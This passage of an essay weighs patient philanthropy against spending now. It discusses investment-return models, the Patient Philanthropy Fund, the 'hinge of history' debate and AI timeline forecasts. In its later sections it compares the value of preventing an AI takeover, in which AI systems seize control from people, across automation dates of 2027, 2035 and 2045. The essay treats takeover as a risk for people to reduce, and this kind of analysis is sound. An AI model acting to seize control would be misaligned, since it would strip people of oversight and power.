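
The case for waiting is stronger when impatient funders support the same cause, as Trammell (2020) discusses in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*. Suppose an impatient funder spends £100 million on a cause now, leaving nothing for later, and a patient funder has £50 million. If there is no interest and returns are logarithmic, an extra pound is worth 1/100 million now, but even the patient funder's last pound is worth 1/50 million if they save everything for later. The patient funder should spend nothing now, because the impatient funder has already spent more than the patient funder would have chosen.

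In a forum discussion of the interview *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimated that a patient funder should invest for about fifty years before spending if they share a narrow cause with one ordinarily impatient funder of the same size. A funder who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until they owned a large fraction of the world's wealth, perhaps a thousand years. He added that such a fund would probably never get there, but that waiting would still produce the most welfare in expectation.

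### A rule for small donors

A small donor can ignore diminishing returns, because their money hardly changes the total. Suppose investments return r a year, the donor has a chance d each year of losing the money or the opportunity to use it, and influentialness falls by a fraction f each year. A pound spent now does one unit of good. A pound kept for a year becomes 1 + r pounds, remains usable with probability 1 − d, and does 1 − f units of good per pound. Its expected value is (1 + r)(1 − d)(1 − f), and waiting is better if this is more than 1. When the rates are small, this is roughly r − d > f, meaning that the return, less the yearly chance of loss, exceeds the rate at which influentialness falls.

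MacAskill uses the example of a 5% return after inflation, which multiplies money about 17,000 times in 200 years. With a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, the money has only a 13% chance of lasting that long, and the expected multiple falls to about 2,300. Influentialness would have to fall by about 3.8% every year for two centuries to cancel that out. The result is very sensitive to the chance of loss:

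| Yearly chance of loss | Expected multiple after 200 years at 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17,000 |
| 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 300 |
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |

Comparing this year with the next isn't always enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose the chance of loss is 1% a year, and influentialness falls by 10% a year for 20 years, then stays level. After 20 years, a saved pound does only about a quarter as much good as a pound spent today. After about 55 years, the saved pound does more good, so a donor who can save for that long should still wait.

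The rule also shows that the hinge claim isn't enough to decide whether to save. If this is the most influential year in history but influentialness is falling by only 1% a year, a donor with a 5% return and a 1% yearly chance of loss should save. Saving could also be a mistake even if the hinge claim is false. In the 2019 comments, MacAskill said that the chance that an earlier event has already settled the future lowers a time's influentialness. In the chapter, he instead includes the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate, which is part of d here. By the chapter's measure, people in 2200 could therefore be more influential than we are, even if the chance that they get to use our money is too small to justify saving it. With the same 5% return, a 6% yearly chance of loss and no change in influentialness, a pound saved for 200 years is worth about seven pence.

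Ordinary estimates of existential risk are much too low to cancel a 5% return on investment. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year. Cancelling the return would take a risk of about 5% a year, which would make extinction or lock-in more likely than not within about 15 years, and only people with very short AI timelines believe that.

### Whether the money would survive

The other part of d is the chance that the fund fails or changes its purpose. MacAskill argued in the comments on the 2019 post that this chance is below 2% a year for a small fund, but one commenter thought it was far higher. The little evidence available on individuals suggested that, over five years, 11% of one group and 18% of another abandoned their values each year. The commenter guessed that charities keep to their founding values for about a decade after their founders leave. If the chance of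 loss were 10% a year, saving for centuries would be hopeless.

MacAskill replied that a fund could do better if its founders wrote down precise values, chose their successors with great care and spread the money across several countries. He contrasted this with Benjamin Franklin, who left money for loans to apprentices, a purpose tied to the conditions of his time. The commenter answered that religious institutions had also had explicit creeds and planned successions, but that few had kept their original values for a century. Another commenter knew of no reliable way to pass resources to future centuries. MacAskill noted that some drift may be welcome, because later trustees may understand better what is worth doing. Wiblin and colleagues give the example of the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original charter limited them to white Christian men.

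Uncertainty about the loss rate seems to favour waiting. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the expected multiple after 200 years is still about 1,150, almost all of it from the 1% case. But this assumes that a fund thousands of times larger can do thousands of times more good. Shulman replied that growth can't keep making up for a fund's shrinking chance of success, because owning 99.9% of the world's wealth would achieve little more than owning 99%. Governments would also be more likely to tax or seize a fund that owned much of the world.

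### The dispute over giving to the poor

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) compares two ways to use $10 billion. A donor could invest it at 7% and give poor people $8.68 trillion in 2126, or give them the money now and let them invest it. The final sum is the same, but in the second case poor people own the money throughout and can spend it if they need to.

Trammell replied that Bouchard's objection overlooks his central assumption that people care too little about their own futures and their descendants. If so, a funder who wants the best for all of them should be more patient than the present generation would like. Another commenter made the same point, noting that parents and grandparents would spend some of the money before it reached the people alive in 2126. This answers Bouchard only if those later people need the money more. Someone else cited trials in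 which a durable tin roof gave a poor household a return of at least 19% a year, far more than an index fund.

Bouchard also argues that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, about 1,360 times as much. The invested money would grow only 868-fold, so it would save about 1.2 million lives. Bouchard says the result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow. Trammell replied that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than now, so waiting 100 years could still be a mistake.

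Bouchard also thinks governments would almost certainly outlaw patient funds that became as rich as their supporters hope, and cites Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies already prohibit them. This seems the more serious problem for funds meant to last many centuries, because most of their expected value comes from cases in which they grow enormous.

The figures in this exchange concern poverty, where researchers can at least estimate the cost of helping someone. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* concedes that no simple model describes how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The forum post *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that longtermists spend more now, even if they expect the most important events to come much later.

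### What people have tried

Some charities have lasted for centuries. Wiblin and colleagues point to ScotsCare, a London charity that celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011, and to Islamic charitable endowments. These examples don't show how often charities fail, because people remember the ones that lasted.

The main modern attempt to invest for later is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, run by Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. According to *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020), Trammell's work and MacAskill's post prompted the idea. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021) reported that the fund had launched with $1 million, with a plan to develop it for ten years before making it a separate charity. The fund is a special trust under UK law and holds its money in a global index fund.

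In an undated account, Founders Pledge values the fund at £1.99 million ($2.58 million). This includes £1.52 million in donations and a gain of £470,000 since the first investment in February 2022. The total is about a quarter of the $10 million at which its organisers thought it could start to invest in private companies. A few years of rising share prices can't show whether its trustees will keep to its purpose for a century.

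Much more money remains unspent outside any such fund. Shulman estimated in 2019 that people in effective altruism, including those who had yet to join, were spending perhaps 1–2% or less of their combined resources each year, because large donors kept most of their wealth invested and small donors had yet to earn most of their income. MacAskill agreed, but said spending was low mainly because good projects were hard to manage and future earnings were hard to borrow against, and that few people had planned it that way. He favoured a mixture of spending and saving.

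The Patient Philanthropy Fund gives away less than 1% of its money each year until, in the words of Founders Pledge, "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". Its managers will have to recognise that time. One commenter on the 2019 post suggested that they should spend heavily if the evidence ever indicates a 1% chance of a hinge and they don't expect to see a chance that high again for a thousand years. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, Trammell thought patient funders should probably keep waiting, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were therefore already willing to pay.

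## What AI timelines change

In 2019 MacAskill's best guess was that past trends would continue. A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* replied that growth has long been speeding up. World output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten) over human history, and the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the growth rate rose by one more, output could grow by another nine orders of magnitude in a single century, more than in all of history so far.

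In the commenter's most cautious model, two revolutions interrupted steady growth, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry between 1600 and 1900. Output grew roughly a hundredfold between the two revolutions, and each revolution made growth more than ten times faster. Output should grow another tenfold within about a century, so the commenter thought the chance of a third revolution in that time was certainly above 10%. This argument measures time by how much happens in it, as Ord's count of lives does, but it also gives a reason to pick out the coming century, which Hanson's argument from growth does not.

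### Whether growth really accelerates

In a stronger version of the argument, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. If output is Y and its growth rate is aY, then Y increases by aY² a year. Output at time t is then Y = 1/(a(T − t)), which becomes infinite at a definite date, T. The economist Michael Kremer proposed this pattern in 1993, and if it had continued, growth would have become infinite early in this century.

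*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found very little support for the view that economic growth has been accelerating over the long run. Most figures for ancient growth are extremely unreliable. Kremer's estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth did speed up around the industrial revolution, but a one-off change explains the evidence at least as well as long-run acceleration does.

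One commenter replied that throwing out the bad data removes only one point in favour of continuous acceleration. Growth has still sped up over the very long run, and again since 1500, when the records are better. Karnofsky takes a middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, and calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Garfinkel's criticism most weakens projections of when the next jump in growth will come. The cautious model relies only on the two revolutions, though two events are very few to estimate a rate from. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run, argues more modestly that growth has sped up before and nobody is sure why, so it would be strange to rule out another acceleration.

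Even a third revolution wouldn't have to be the hinge of history, because people might not know enough to influence where it led.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asked how strong the evidence about AI must be before people should take such forecasts seriously. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular by automating scientific research. He put the chance of it arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that people would soon stop being the main force in world events and, if so, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the two-thirds estimate by these two minimums gives about one in six. Overall,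 he put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%.

Karnofsky granted that this sounds wild, and that a count of centuries gives a prior of less than 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But someone who expects a galaxy-wide civilisation should expect it to begin fairly early. If people will launch it within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one. Karnofsky said this prior was still about a hundred times too low to support his own figures. He needed evidence with a Bayes factor between 180 and 430.

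Karnofsky cites a report that estimates the chance of human-level AI from the short history of attempts to build it. The report imagines someone who knows only how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. Using a method related to Laplace's rule, this person would put the chance of human-level AI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. MacAskill had complained that the results of such rules depend on when you start counting. The start date matters less here than his complaint suggests, because the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research time and computing power ever used, even if you start counting at the beginning of civilisation.

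Karnofsky conceded that steady growth in rich countries made him sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

### Why MacAskill changed his view

In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Asked about his earlier doubts, he contrasted the "outside view", which means reasoning from how rarely people live at a crucial moment and expecting broad trends to continue, with the "inside view", which means reasoning from how a particular process works. For example, in early 2020 anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically, however unusual such a change would be.

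MacAskill had informally tracked people's predictions since 2017, the year he remembers writing his sceptical piece. He thought inside-view reasoners in his circle had been consistently right about COVID-19, the arrival of a vaccine, solar power and how AI would progress as developers used more computing power. Some had bet money on their views and done far better than the market.

This record is rather weak, since he chose the cases himself and wished he had kept score more formally. He also admitted that superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his present views, which is a problem for an argument based on track records.

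His other reasons concern AI directly. Models were already doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to improve AI themselves. Investment in AI was also growing at a pace that can't last, because AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large share only once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Ten years of such a surge would multiply it by more than three million, or six and a half factors of ten. If investment then levelled off and computing power grew by, say, 40% a year, the next decade would add only one and a half factors of ten. So if human-level AI needs some unknown number of further factors of ten, it is much more likely to arrive during the surge than in the decade after it, which is the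 kind of evidence the restricted claim needs.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This hardly affects the combined total yet, because AI still contributes so little to it.

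Suppose human researchers do 1 unit of work a year and AI does 0.01 units, and that each year the human contribution grows by 4% while AI's grows tenfold. The total goes from 1.01 to 1.14 after one year, 2.08 after two and 11.1 after three. Someone watching only the total would see little warning. This weakens the objection that growth would already be speeding up if AI were about to transform the economy.

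They illustrate the change by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Three months pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology speeds up but people and institutions don't, so they have about a tenth of the time to respond to each event.

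"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that a decade in which AI drives a century's worth of technological progress would force a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, on new weapons, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and who controls the most capable AI. Later AI could help with some of these decisions, but agreements to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will end up with the most power. If so, people alive now have a chance to make such agreements that later generations won't have.

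However, shorter deadlines also make it harder to know enough to act well, so a momentous decade need not be an influential one.

The speed-up may also be smaller than they expect. MacAskill himself points out that a proper trial of how diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years, and that new drugs would still need human trials and regulatory approval. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, and judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but said high confidence in it was unwarranted.

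### Whether this meets the 2019 standard

Under MacAskill's old prior, the hinge claim would need a Bayes factor of about 11,000 to become 10% likely. A few good forecasts about viruses and solar panels provide far weaker evidence than that. If MacAskill now thinks the hinge claim is fairly likely, he has in effect given up the old prior as a starting point for judging AI.

There is a good case for giving up the doubt that we live at the most influential time. Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 already accounts for how early we live, and the Bayes factor of 100 that MacAskill allowed in 2019 raises it to about 9%. The recent evidence about AI then has to add only a little more support.

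The new evidence about AI timelines clearly sets us apart from earlier people, since nobody in the past hundred centuries had machines that could do research. It is less clear that it makes ours the most influential time ever, because it doesn't set us apart from later people. If AI arrives and nothing is locked in, people in 2300 will have better AI than ours and may have better opportunities to influence what it does. The new evidence is mostly about how soon AI will come. The case that its arrival will settle the long-run future still rests on the older arguments about value lock-in and the newer one about hard-to-reverse decisions.

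### Waiting when there may be little time

A donor choosing between spending and saving can act on a much lower standard of proof. If there is an even chance of extinction or lock-in within ten years, the yearly risk is about 6.7% (0.933^10 ≈ 0.5), which outweighs a 5% return. At that return, a pound saved for the decade has an expected value of 81 pence, even with no other risk of losing it.

Forecasts now put transformative AI early enough to affect whether this is the most influential time. In 2021, Karnofsky gave even odds that it would arrive by 2060. In February 2025, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030, though Metaculus was using a different definition from Karnofsky's. In 2026, Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that was doubling the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range ran from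 three to a hundred years away.

But these dates are for AI's arrival, and saved money becomes useless only if AI also brings extinction or lock-in. The table shows the expected value of a pound saved at 5% until the date by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming influentialness stays constant and there are no other losses.

| Even chance of transformative AI within | Lock-in always follows | Lock-in follows half the time | Lock-in follows a quarter of the time |
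|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £0.64 | £0.96 | £1.12 |
| 10 years | £0.81 | £1.22 | £1.43 |
| 20 years | £1.33 | £1.99 | £2.32 |

Someone who expects AI within ten years can still have reason to save if they doubt that it will settle everything. With a 50% chance of lock-in within the decade, a very patient donor who saves would still break even after about 14 years if the danger disappeared at the end of the decade. But this assumes that money is as useful after the danger as before it. If this decade is influential because people can still prevent a bad lock-in, most of that influence will be gone by then.

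AI might also raise the return on investments. Suppose it reached 30% a year, the rate of world economic growth that Karnofsky calls explosive. By the simple rule, waiting would be better unless the yearly risk was above 23%. But if the whole economy also grew by 30% a year, the donor's share of the world's wealth would stay the same. Where influence depends on outbidding other people, for instance for land in space or a stake in an AI company, the donor would gain no influence by waiting, and any risk of lock-in would favour spending sooner. Higher returns would help more with things that AI makes cheaper, such as research, provided there is still time to use the results.

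### Which timelines offer the most influence

People who expect AI soon often say they should plan for the earliest dates, because few others are prepared for them and the danger would be greatest. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill question this. They compare how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

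The value of preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second part by multiplying four probabilities:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
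| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. Taylor and MacAskill both favour 2035. A very early date leaves little time to prevent a small group from seizing power. A late one makes it more likely that China will lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese dominance. The future is worth less in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case, so a person would have to reduce takeover risk by 29% more on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's, to do as much good.

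They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this, and so should focus on the shorter timelines. Funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. If progress is slower, funders may also have time to hire large numbers of AI workers that are about as capable as people and still under human control. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour focusing on 2045, because on that timeline people are more likely to avoid a takeover and will understand more.

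These numbers are uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, and their estimates of the future's value in the 2027 case differ almost fivefold. Their point that reducing a risk is worth more when the future it protects is likely to go well depends less on the exact numbers. For funders, the result supports saving for several years, far less than the centuries that patient philanthropists have in mind.

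Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive instead of picking one. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for its arriving soon, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes that long keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

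One reader replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. They gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also thought that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. If automation would make the work useless, these odds reduce the expected value of Ord's five-year project by half instead of a fifth.
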